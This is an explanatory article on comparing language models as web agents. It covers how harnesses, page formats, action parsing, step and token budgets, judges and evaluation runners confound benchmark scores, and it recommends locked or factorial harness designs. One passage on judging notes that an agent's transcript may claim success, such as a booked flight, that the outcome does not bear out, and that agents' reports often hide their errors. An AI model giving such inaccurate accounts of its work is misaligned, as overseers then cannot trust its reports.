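# Comparing models as web agents under one shared harness

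## The parts of a web agent and how each affects its score

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it opens pages, types into search boxes, clicks buttons and reports when it has finished. A model, usually a language model that can also read images, chooses each action. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software that shows the model each page, turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes, and ends the run. Researchers test web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and publish the share of tasks that each agent completed, often under the model's name alone.

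Two such numbers come from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites that Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, completed 42.3% of the tasks (127) and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% (120). Neither model is recent by the standards of late 2026, but HAL names the harness behind each score, which many newer announcements do not. GPT-5 ran in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Claude Sonnet 4 ran in Browser-Use, a browser automation framework. These two scores cannot show whether GPT-5 is the better model for web tasks, because many things besides the model go into a run.

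### One task through the loop

Suppose a web agent has to find size 9 running shoes on a shop's website, keep only those under $80 and sort them by price. Most web agents handle a task like this in a loop. In the dominant design, as researchers at Microsoft describe it, the model receives the current state of the page at each step and predicts the next operation in the same browser session.

A web agent gets its goal from the benchmark and additional instructions from the harness, and the two can conflict. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web research questions, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that under the harness they used with it, agents were instructed to return an answer anyway and set a separate success field to false. As a result, some models submitted an explanation of why they were abstaining,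 which was scored as an answer.

Next the browser loads the shop's front page. The site sends HTML, the page's source code, which the browser turns into a tree of elements (menus, headings, checkboxes) called the document object model, or DOM. This step depends on the website, which may have sold out of size 9, redesigned its filter menu since last week, or put up a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out.

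The harness gives the model an observation, which is its rendering of the page. The observation might be some of the HTML, the accessibility tree (a compact text outline of the page's elements that browsers make for assistive technology such as screen readers), or a screenshot. Screenshots may have numbered labels drawn over the things an agent can click, a format called Set-of-Marks. In the text formats, each element usually has an identifier, so the checkbox for size 9 might appear as element 169. BrowserGym, an open library that gives web agents a standard browser to work in, supplies the DOM, the accessibility tree, the identifiers and the screenshot together. It leaves filtering and formatting to each agent's own code (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*). If that code cuts too much from a long page, the model may never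 receive the size filter.

Small choices in an agent's setup can change its score a lot. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, up from an earlier 64.7%. The company attributed the new score to a setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution.

The harness now writes the prompt from the goal, the rules, a list of permitted actions, some record of earlier steps and the current observation. The record matters because the model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness feeds back to it, a point central to the argument of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In the shoe task, if the harness drops the record of ticking "size 9", the model may click the box again and untick it.

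The model then reads the prompt and produces text, perhaps some reasoning followed by a command to click element 169. The text depends on the exact version of the model and on its reasoning setting, which controls how much it thinks before answering, so "GPT-5" without a setting doesn't fully identify what was tested. More thinking does not always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings of the same model across their benchmarks, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of 36 cases.

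A browser cannot execute a paragraph of text, so the harness has to extract a command from it, a step called action parsing. The set of commands the harness accepts, called the action space, varies. BrowserGym can take a click on a numbered element, a click at a pair of screen coordinates, a key press or a snippet of raw code. Each depends differently on the model's grounding, its ability to link an intended action to the right element or point on the page. Picking "169" from a list, for example, takes a different skill from locating a small checkbox in a picture. If the model gets the format slightly wrong, the harness may repair the command, ask for another try or waste the step, so the same reply can produce a successful click in one harness and a failure in another.

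The browser then tries to carry out the command, which sometimes fails. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show an agent trying to press Google's search button while the auto-complete menu covers it. The browser raises an error, and BrowserGym includes the message in the next observation, so the model can try to correct its mistake. If a harness discarded the message, the model would receive an unchanged page with no explanation. If the click works, the shop shows a shorter list of shoes, and the loop starts again with the new page.

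A run ends when the model announces that it has finished or when it reaches the harness's limit on steps, called the step budget. In the AssistantBench logs that Kapoor and colleagues published, agents counted their steps against a budget of 20, whereas the same team's general-purpose harness allows 200. One agent had been looking for the smallest house sold on Prince Edward Island within a range of dates. On its last step, it wrote a long explanation of why it could not be sure, and the grader treated this as an attempted answer. A budget can also separate models that would otherwise tie. If one model needs 12 steps for a task and another needs 25, the slower one fails with a limit of 20, but both pass with a limit of 30.

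The last part is the judge, which may be a program, another language model or a person. An agent's own report is poor evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, in which an agent may say that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. The two can still differ now that agents are stronger. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 office tasks, but when agents lost points, mostly by misreading values on the screen, their own reports usually didn't reveal the error.

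An evaluator cannot inspect a live shop's database, so the judge has to work from a record of the run. OSU NLP, the research group that keeps the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, asks everyone who scores runs automatically to use o4-mini as the judge and to give it a detailed record of the actions, without the agent's own statements. It asks for this because judges differ. Xue and colleagues found that an earlier way of scoring web agents agreed poorly with human judgment, which helped inflate published results.

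### The harness and the evaluation runner

The evaluation runner starts the runs, gives each one a clean machine, enforces time limits, saves the logs and adds up the results. It is easy to confuse with the harness because people use the word "harness" for both. Anthropic calls the runner an "evaluation harness" and the software around the model an "agent harness". HAL calls the runner "the harness" and calls SeeAct and Browser-Use "scaffolds".

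HAL's runner accepts any agent that exposes one small Python function, which takes in a task and returns an answer. The agent's developer decides what happens inside that function. GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use went through the same runner on the same benchmark, but they received different observations and instructions and used different commands. Leaderboard readers therefore can't assume that a "standardized harness" in HAL's sense is a shared harness, meaning one configuration of prompts, page format, parsing and limits that every model in the comparison uses.

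Runners do affect the results. If a provider refuses an agent's request because of a rate limit and the agent doesn't report the failure, the runner records a wrong answer. Logging errors can also distort cost figures. For the opening pair, HAL originally reported costs of $171 for GPT-5 and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4, about nine times as much. In October 2026, a notice on HAL's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, warned that its logging had counted some responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of some models but didn't affect others. If the error affected only the Claude run, the true ratio is below five.

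### Why a score belongs to the whole system

A confound is something that differs between two results along with the thing one wants to measure, and that could produce the difference by itself. In the opening pair the thing to measure is the model, and the harness is the confound. It is certainly strong enough. HAL also ran GPT-5 in Browser-Use, where it completed 32.0% of the tasks, or 96 of them. The model was the same and it solved 31 fewer tasks, over four times the gap that the two headline scores seemed to reveal. Claude Sonnet 4, moved the other way into SeeAct, fell from 40.0% to 36.7%. GPT-5 is ahead when both models use SeeAct, and Claude Sonnet 4 is ahead when both use Browser-Use. (HAL ran each combination only once, so luck has some part in all four figures.)

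Zhang and colleagues point out that people read a published score as a fact about the model, a measure of progress on the benchmark, or a fact about the complete agent. Only the last reading holds without further work. Someone deciding whether to deploy GPT-5 in SeeAct can use the 42.3% score as it is, but drawing a conclusion about GPT-5 itself requires changing only the model and keeping everything else the same. If two agents differ in both model and harness, the gap between their scores is the sum of the two effects. These effects may work in opposite directions, so a weaker model in a better harness can score higher. Separating them takes simple arithmetic, but it requires scores for all four combinations of the two models and two harnesses, not just the two published scores.

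"Everything else" includes the evaluation protocol: the tasks, their starting states, the budgets, the number of attempts and the scoring. When the research institute Ai2 (2026) announced its open web model MolmoWeb, it reported that on Online-Mind2Web and one other benchmark, MolmoWeb with four parallel attempts per task beat the best single-attempt result of every model Ai2 had evaluated. Ai2 disclosed the difference in attempts, but extra attempts can raise a score substantially without any change to the model. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

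Most published scores for Online-Mind2Web reflect several of these differences at once. Browser Use, the company behind the harness of that name, has compiled a list of scores from 55% to 97%, with its own product at the top. The list gives Claude Sonnet 4 61%, far above either of HAL's figures for the same model, in a computer-use setup that another company reported. It gives GPT-5.4 93%, with a note that OpenAI published neither its judge nor its harness. Steel.dev, which has a rival list, warns that the top two entries on its list used different judges and are "not directly comparable". An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 has 86% on one list and 90.5% on the other.

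A shared harness and a fixed protocol remove this confusion, so any remaining gap in scores comes from how the models perform in that harness. The gap still may not reflect web ability alone, since one model may handle the chosen page format or command syntax better. Causes other than the ability under test that remain after the harness and protocol are fixed are called residual confounds.

### How rare shared-harness comparisons were

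Before running their own tests, Kapoor and colleagues searched papers, company announcements and public leaderboards for earlier results on HAL's nine benchmarks. They looked for 12 configurations of nine models, some at two reasoning settings. They found results for four or more of the models in the same harness on only two benchmarks. Judging by the paper's appendix, those two were GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

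There were fewer earlier results for browsing itself. AssistantBench had none for any of the 12 configurations. Online-Mind2Web had three: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a computer-use harness, the same model at a higher reasoning setting with no harness named, and OpenAI's o3 in an agent called ACT-1. No two of these results shared a named harness, so readers in mid-2025 had no sound basis for comparing o3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that benchmark.

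Two in seven would be a fairer count than two in nine. HAL is itself the official leaderboard for two of the benchmarks, so the survey had no outside results to list for them. The survey also covered only models that were current in 2025. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues had run a controlled comparison of six models from the GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families across six web benchmarks, using a common agent framework, but developers were already replacing those models. HAL's own results have also aged. The team ran ten configurations in both SeeAct and Browser-Use, then paused adding new models, and the newest model on its *Online Mind2Web* page dates from August 2025.

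## Choosing between one shared harness, each model's own harness, and a grid

An evaluator can compare two models as web agents by running both in one shared harness, running each in its native harness (the one its maker built or tuned for it), or using a grid, in which both models run in each of several harnesses.

A shared harness shows which model does better in that harness. In the web benchmark *WebArena-Pro* (2026), for example, models run in GenericAgent, an agent program that uses BrowserGym, and each gets the same task, browser view and set of actions. Running each model in its own harness, such as OpenAI's GPT in Codex and Anthropic's Claude in Claude Code, shows which complete product does better. A grid shows how much the result depends on the harness. HAL comes close to a grid. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that it typically uses more than one harness, both for Online-Mind2Web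 and for its other benchmarks.

A comparison can easily mix these designs by accident. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs three page formats in one BrowserGym-based harness and also offers the same tasks through Browser-Use. A step is one action in the BrowserGym formats but can hold up to four in Browser-Use, where a 20-step budget therefore allows up to 80 actions. For this reason, *ComponentBench* treats Browser-Use as a reference point and does not rank it as a fourth format on equal terms.

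### Splitting the gap between two scores

Write Y(m,h) for the score of model m in harness h. Suppose a published table gives model a's score in harness h1 and model b's score in harness h2. To split the gap between them, subtract and add Y(b,h1), the score that b would get in a's harness. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup:

Y(a,h1) − Y(b,h2) = [Y(a,h1) − Y(b,h1)] + [Y(b,h1) − Y(b,h2)]

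The first bracket, the model term, compares two models in one harness, and the second, the harness term, compares one model in two harnesses. If both models share h1, the harness term becomes Y(b,h1) − Y(b,h1), which is zero, leaving only the model term. If each model uses its native harness, both terms remain, and they can't be measured separately because nobody has run b in h1.

One could just as well subtract and add Y(a,h2), the score of a in b's harness. The total is again the same, but the model term is now Y(a,h2) − Y(b,h2), the gap between the models in h2. Nothing guarantees that this equals the gap in h1. The model-harness interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

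I = [Y(a,h1) − Y(b,h1)] − [Y(a,h2) − Y(b,h2)]

If I is zero, switching harnesses changes both models' scores by the same amount. If a leads by g points in h1, its lead in h2 is g − I, so the ranking reverses if I is larger than g.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a large interaction between model and harness in command-line work. On 63 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 when both ran in OpenHands, an open platform for agents. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Switching from OpenHands to PI turned Claude's lead of 8 percentage points into a deficit of 30, an interaction of 38 points.

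A single harness cannot reveal this interaction, because the definition contains four scores and one harness supplies only two. In OpenHands, Claude scored 57% and GPT 49%, but those results are compatible with any pair of scores in PI. Repeating the runs or adding tasks would make the two known scores more precise but give no information about the other two. A grid has a similar limit, because it measures the interaction only among the harnesses it includes, and an untested harness could still behave differently.

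### Lock the harness or vary it on purpose

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) accepts only two designs as valid for comparing models on long tasks. In a locked-harness protocol, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial protocol, the evaluator deliberately varies the harness and reports how much it affects the results.

Their argument starts from control theory and treats the harness as the controller of the agent's loop. One quantity they define is control lag, the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. Suppose the "sort by price" click fails in the running-shoe task. If the error message arrives three steps late, the model spends those steps choosing from an unsorted list. A better model may cause fewer faults, but it cannot shorten the lag. They conclude from this that, among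 models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores on long tasks at least as much as the choice of model.

The relative effects of model and harness depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. In their own experiment on software repair, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models, but they had picked three models with nearly equal coding scores and three harnesses that differed by design. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, 24 of them in a browser, and repeated everything three times. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

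The ratio of harness variance to model variance also doesn't show whether a ranking will carry over to another harness, which depends on the interaction between model and harness. Wang and colleagues prove that this interaction contributes equally to both average variances, so which of them is larger depends only on the main effects. For example, a harness that added ten points to every model's score would raise the harness variance without changing any ranking.

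Zhang and colleagues ask for a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, their order, the environment, the scoring script, the model settings and the stopping rules held constant. Besides the variances and their ratio, they want evaluators to report the number of ranking reversals and partial eta-squared, which is the interaction sum of squares divided by the total of the interaction and error sums of squares. They warn that partial eta-squared tends to be too high in small grids, and that a large value is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal.

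Under either protocol, they want each submission to include a "harness card", a disclosure form with seven headings. Applied to a web agent, it would cover the following:

| Layer | What the card discloses | Example for a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Browser version and step budget |
| Tool | Available tools, their format, the form of error messages | Clicks by element number or by coordinates |
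| Context | Size limit, ordering, compression, memory | How much of a long page the prompt keeps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, rollback, stopping rule | Whether a failed click gets another try |
| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints | Whether outsiders can inspect screenshots and actions |
| Verification | Output parsing, validation, self-checks | Whether the harness repairs a malformed command |
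| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Whether the agent may place an order |

The card does not require anyone to use the same harness. Two complete cards can show where harnesses h1 and h2 differ, but they cannot supply the missing score Y(b,h1), which is model b's score under h1. Without that score, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model, the harness or their interaction, although the card's designers expect two cards to be enough.

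Zhang and colleagues also answer critics who think the problem is already small or will disappear as better models manage their own context and recover from their own errors. They reply that harnesses have instead grown more complex as models improved. Newer evidence is mixed. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks in 126 variants of a harness. When the best and worst tenth of the variants are excluded, GPT-6 Astra scored between 84 and 94 out of 100, so its score hardly depended on the variant. Claude Fable 5, another leading model, ranged from 52 to 88.

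Zhang and colleagues accept that comparing models in one locked harness is valid, but say that any standard harness embeds choices that suit some models better than others. As evidence that the harness can affect models differently, they cite SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test, where adding a search helper reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same ranking of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in a shared harness, in their native harnesses and in the open-source OpenCode. Neither result establishes whether the harness will change the ranking of a new set of models, which is a good reason to run at least a small grid.

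### When the harness is part of the product

The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that separating a model from its harness is artificial because a deployed agent is both together. A model can't book a flight without a harness. For this reason, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which compares five agent harnesses for small models, keeps each one as its developers ship it, with its own prompt, tools, memory rules and test for completion. People install that whole bundle, and giving all five harnesses the same prompt would test configurations that no developer ships.

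The objection is especially strong for web agents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, identifies grounding as the main bottleneck for these agents and recommends designing the page format and the available actions together. If a company has done this for its own model, moving the model into a neutral harness discards part of the company's work.

Zhang and colleagues accept all this as a description of deployment, but they argue that an evaluation comparing models has to isolate the model's part, while a company deploying an agent optimizes the whole. Their argument works for a company that has its own browsing software and wants to swap the model inside it, since the harness will stay fixed. It doesn't work for someone choosing between finished products, because the shared harness removes part of what they would be paying for.

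When the interaction between model and harness is large, a model's contribution differs between h1 and h2. A grid can average over the harnesses, but the average depends on which ones the evaluator chose and how heavily each one counts. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of an agreed measure of distance between harnesses as an open problem. A model comparison is therefore always relative to some software, and the result should name the harness, as in "a beats b in h1".

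A model's own harness may not show the model at its best. Li and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks of terminal work. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of them, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on the third, Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. Most of these margins are small and could easily be luck, since only one run per task was counted (8 points on Terminal-Bench 4 is five tasks). Still, the results don't support treating a model's score in its vendor's harness as an upper bound.

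Costs also varied between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 60% on Terminal-Bench 4 in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in another harness at $19.94 per task. A product comparison that leaves out price can therefore lead readers to choose an agent that scores lower and costs more.

### Models trained for another interface

The main worry about a shared harness is that it may under-elicit some models, meaning that the setup prevents them from doing tasks they could otherwise do. Developers train models on particular tools and command formats, so a model may do badly in a shared harness because it learned different ones.

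Zhao and colleagues found that changing the action interface can reverse which model scores higher. One of their interfaces has a single tool for every action and gives screen positions on a scale from 0 to 999. Another has separate functions for clicking, dragging and typing, and takes positions in pixels. With the separate functions, Kimi K3 scored 87.66 out of 100 and Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.90. With the single tool and everything else fixed, Kimi scored 32.72 and Qwen scored 81.64, so the gap between them shifted by almost 108 points. The average effect over 18 matched setups was smaller but in the same direction. Switching from the single tool to the separate functions raised Kimi's score by 39 points and lowered Qwen's by 34.

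One task required inserting an audio file into a presentation. Qwen completed it with the single tool. With the separate functions, it wrote the click position as "[780]" instead of 780. The harness rejected three attempts without explaining the error, then ended the run with a score of zero before Qwen had clicked on anything. When the researchers had the harness report such errors, Qwen recovered from the vast majority of them. Some under-elicitation therefore comes from an overly strict parser, which an evaluator can fix for every model at once.

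Training a model in one harness can also damage its existing ability to use another. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) distinguish task competence (knowing how to solve the problem) from interface competence (carrying out the solution through a given harness). They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a larger model's successful runs in a harness with built-in tool calls. On a test of multi-turn tool use, its score rose from 44.6% to 53.8% in that harness but fell from 33.5% to 0.1% in one that expected commands as JSON, a common data format.

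The reverse experiment tested whether the task knowledge was still there. A model that had learned the tasks only through other harnesses scored 8.5% in the tool-call harness. A model that had only practiced operating the tool-call harness, with instructions that dictated each action, scored 32.5%. A model trained on both scored 58.8%. This showed that the first model had the task knowledge but could not use it through the tool-call harness.

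Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, did not cause such a collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model is a weak guide to large commercial models, and how much of this applies to them depends on how their makers train them. But the basic failure also occurs in bigger models. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Nemotron-3 30B had only a command line but kept calling tools from its training that did not exist there. Two thirds of its runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way.

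*Beyond Final Scores* provides evidence on the other side. Its shared harness was Claude Code, which should have favored Claude. But moving GPT-5.5 and Kimi into their own harnesses raised their average scores by only 0.019 and 0.055, and the ranking did not change.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that tuning the shared harness separately for each model makes direct comparison difficult and invites hill-climbing, meaning repeated adjustment until the benchmark score goes up. It recommends using a standardized harness to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the best agents can do. It also advises evaluators to connect to each model through the right interface. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the generic one.

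An evaluator can also choose a shared harness that suits several models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) scores each harness by how close it brings each model to that model's best result in any harness tested. OpenCode had the best overall fit, with similar scores for all three models compared. Such a harness is a better basis for comparison than one that favors a single model. If a model does much worse than the others in the shared harness, running it in its native harness too will show whether the problem is the model itself or how it works with the shared harness.

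### How much of the work to leave to the model

Two shared harnesses can be equally fair to all models and still measure different things, because one does more of the task by itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied this on ComtradeBench. (They are a different group from the Zhang team behind the harness card.) An agent in this benchmark downloads trade records page by page from a simulated data service, which inserts duplicates, summary rows and temporary errors. The agent has to submit a complete and clean set of records. The researchers define three levels of automation:

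- **L0:** The harness retries failed requests, goes through the pages, removes duplicates and submits the result. The model only fills in a few slots, such as which query to run.
- **L1:** The harness handles the paging and writes the final file. The model decides whether to retry or skip after an error.
- **L2:** The model does all of it, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

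At L0, seven models submitted byte-identical data. On the benchmark's original leaderboard, which used this level, Kimi and Claude both had 97.5 points, and a script with no language model in it had 96.8. At L2 the team scored eight models against the true records, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and wrong entries. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, GPT-4o 0.805, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B got 0.000. (The original scoring program also had to go. It graded the form of a submission, and it gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones.)

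The zeros at L2 need careful interpretation, however. With L1's help, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. At L2 it also retrieved data but submitted an empty file, so its zero reflects a failure to copy out the results rather than poor judgment about errors and duplicates. The strongest models had a similar problem on a task with 750 records. Each record took about 54 tokens (word fragments) to write, and the models had an output limit of 6,000 or 12,000 tokens, so none could have scored above 0.46. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.043. The team left this task out of its ranking.

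L1 should have separated decisions from clerical work, but no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so the models' decisions did not differ. ComtradeBench involves no browser, and its L2 ranking is based on five tasks, so its levels are more useful for comparing web agents than its numbers are.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model's ability only if the harness leaves the relevant decisions to the model. In the shoe task, a heavily automated harness might close pop-ups, retry failed clicks and collect the results from every page. Automatic retries would prevent a benchmark from measuring how well the model recovers from failed clicks. They are fine if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model picks the right shoes, because leaving them out would add failures unrelated to that choice.

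Two checks help find the right level. An evaluator can run a fixed script in place of the model; if the script scores about as well as the models do, the harness accounts for their scores. The evaluator can also report how often each model answered, separately from the quality of its answers. When Wang and colleagues measured this on two groups of tasks, a model's answer rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions it answered in every harness, its scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points.

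### Which design for which decision

A full grid takes many runs. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 for their 107 tasks. It is often enough to run all the models in one harness and then test the top two or three in a second, since an interaction between model and harness matters most where it could change the winner.

| Who is deciding | What they need to know | Design | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
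| Model buyer, with browsing software already in place | Which model works best in our software? | Shared harness, ideally the buyer's own | A public ranking from another harness may not carry over, so test the leading candidates again |
| Product buyer | Which finished agent does our tasks best for the money? | Each product as sold, with the same tasks, judge and limits on time and cost | The winner may owe its lead to the harness; include a third-party harness if switching is possible |
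| Benchmark author | Which ranking can other people interpret? | Shared harness for all models with a full harness card, plus a small grid for a few of them | A script without a model should score poorly, and failures to answer need their own column |
| Researcher claiming progress | Did the new model or the new harness cause the gain? | At least a two-by-two grid: old and new model, each in the old and new harness | If the gain appears in only one harness, the claim should name that harness |

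## Fixing the harness and the run settings

Two evaluators can run the same models in the same harness on the same benchmark and still get different rankings, because a harness leaves many settings open. These include the step limit, the length of the prompt, which company serves each model and how much reasoning each model is allowed. An evaluator should fix these settings before seeing any test scores, because afterwards it is hard not to prefer the ones that produced the expected winner.

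### From choosing the harness to the full run

The evaluator chooses the harness first and writes down why. One advantage of reusing an earlier study's settings is that nobody can have chosen them by looking at the new results. When Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues compared six models through BrowserGym in 2024, they took their agent's settings from a study that Boisvert and colleagues had published earlier that year. They changed only one setting, but that change later made one of their conclusions uncertain.

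Any tuning has to be done on tasks that will not count toward the score. BrowserGym provides a default split for each benchmark. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports that the split for WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping, forum and software-development sites, has 431 training tasks and 381 test tasks. An evaluator can try out prompts and page formats on the training tasks and keep the test tasks for scoring.

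Every model should get the same tuning effort. If someone spends a week adjusting the prompts for one model and an hour on another, the shared harness suits the first model better. One workable rule is to run every candidate setting with every model on the same tuning tasks and keep the setting with the highest average score. The average should give each developer equal weight. Otherwise, a comparison of three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic will tend to produce a harness that suits OpenAI's models. A few settings, such as the parameter that controls reasoning, have to differ between models. For these, each model should get the same number of tuning attempts.

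Then the evaluator freezes everything by saving the code under an identifier that cannot change (a commit hash, in the version-control system Git), along with the full prompts and the version of every software package. If a bug turns up later, the evaluator should fix it and rerun all the models, because rerunning only the model that the bug hurt would give it a second chance that the others didn't get.

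The record should also identify each model by a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", because "GPT-5" can mean different weights in different months. For an open-weight model, which many companies may serve, it should include the company and the numerical precision it uses.

Once the budgets are set, the evaluators run a few dozen tuning tasks through the whole pipeline with every model, as a pilot, and read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running the official "few-shot" agent on TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents. That agent puts worked examples in the prompt, and their log analysis later showed that the examples came from the test set, so they threw out all of its results. Checking a single pilot prompt against the test file would have exposed the leak for almost nothing.

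The full run should alternate between the models over a few days instead of finishing one before starting the next. If a website or a provider's servers change halfway through, the change affects all the models about equally. The logs should hold every prompt and reply, the model name the provider returned, token counts by type, all errors and the reason each run ended.

### Which budget to equalize

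An agent can run out of steps, tokens, time or money, and setting the same limit on one of these for every model doesn't equalize the others. All six models in the 2024 experiment had the same step limits, but o1 Mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did far more reasoning before each action than GPT-4o. It produced 38.1 million tokens of output, while GPT-4o produced 2.8 million.

When comparing models, it is still usually best to give them all the same step limit. A step means the same for every model in one harness, and it does not depend on prices or on how busy a provider is. The limit should be high enough that few runs reach it, or the test will partly measure how few steps a model needs. On WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an average of 6.8 steps with a limit of 30, so the limit probably mattered little. On the second level of WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, it averaged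 33.8 steps with a limit of 50, so the limit may well have cut off many runs. The evaluator can count these cases in a pilot and then raise the limit for every model before the freeze.

A token limit stops a model from thinking at great length within each step. It works better as a generous safety cap than as the main budget, because providers count tokens differently and the same limit may allow one model more text than another.

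Time limits are worse for this purpose. Kapoor and colleagues consider their timing data unreliable because they ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, and the provider's rate limits, the network and the server load all affected the speed. A strict time limit could fail a model because its provider's servers were busy. Someone buying a finished product does care about speed, but measuring it properly requires running tasks one at a time.

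People paying for an agent care most about its cost in dollars, but prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a ranking at equal cost can go out of date even if the models don't change. Dollars and tokens can also lead to different recommendations. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best accuracy for their token use on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when they counted dollars instead. If evaluators log tokens by type, readers can recalculate costs at current prices.

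Reasoning settings are the hardest to match. In LiteLLM, a library that HAL uses to connect to model providers, "high" gives Anthropic's models a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. For reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI, HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page lists 1,024 tokens for "low" and 2,048 for "medium". OpenAI does not disclose what its own labels mean in tokens. Two models that ran at "high" may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

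Matching the amounts of thinking may not be fair either, because some models do worse with more of it. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro carry out generated tasks on six websites, with another instance of the model judging success. The agent did better with a reduced thinking budget on all six. On the shopping site, for example, it completed 80.8% of the tasks, compared with 68.8% at the default setting. The best solution is to run each model at two or more settings and report each score with the number of tokens used. If that costs too much, the evaluator can use the tuning tasks to choose each model's setting, applying the same rule to every model.

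### BrowserGym and AgentLab

BrowserGym and its companion AgentLab automate much of this procedure. AgentLab runs the evaluations, and its included agent program, GenericAgent, is the harness.

Web benchmarks used to come with their own code, so testing one agent on six of them meant adapting it six times. BrowserGym puts all six behind a common interface, so an agent written for one can run on the others. To compare models, an evaluator keeps the same agent, GenericAgent, and changes only the model it calls.

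BrowserGym also includes suggested settings for each benchmark, based on advice from the benchmark's creators. They cover which actions to allow, how many steps a model can take, and how many seeds to use per task. A seed is a number that fixes a task's random details, so that every model gets the same version. MiniWoB, a collection of 125 tiny synthetic tasks, gets 10 steps and five seeds per task. WebArena gets 30 steps and needs no seeds, because its tasks have no random details. These settings are optional, so evaluators have to report whether they used them.

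GenericAgent has about 20 options that can be switched on or off. In the 2024 experiment the model received the accessibility tree without the HTML, and screenshots only on VisualWebArena, whose tasks require images. The prompt listed all of the model's earlier actions and reasoning and any error from its last action, and it included an example of a correct reply. The model had to reason in writing and then give exactly one action. (If the harness could not parse the reply, the model got a few more attempts.)

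For each study, AgentLab records the versions of the benchmark and software packages, the commit hash, the operating system and the time. The evaluator can add the results to a shared file called the reproducibility journal. With many entries over months, evaluators can see whether scores on a benchmark have drifted. The public leaderboard also has a column for reproduced results, which shows the range of scores other people got with the same agent.

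ReproducibilityAgent repeats an old GenericAgent run by carrying out the recorded actions again on the same task and seed, then displays the differences between the old and new prompts. If a website has renamed a menu, for example, the new name will appear among the differences. The first few steps are the most useful to compare because the two runs can diverge quickly after one difference.

Since the replay repeats old actions without querying the model, it can detect a change in the website or the software but not in the model. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a company may update a commercial model without changing its version name. One way to detect such an update is to run the same ten tasks with the model at the start and end of the study.

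### The six-model experiment of 2024

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used this setup for what they describe as the first large experiment with web agents across several benchmarks. These are the main success rates in percent, with standard errors:

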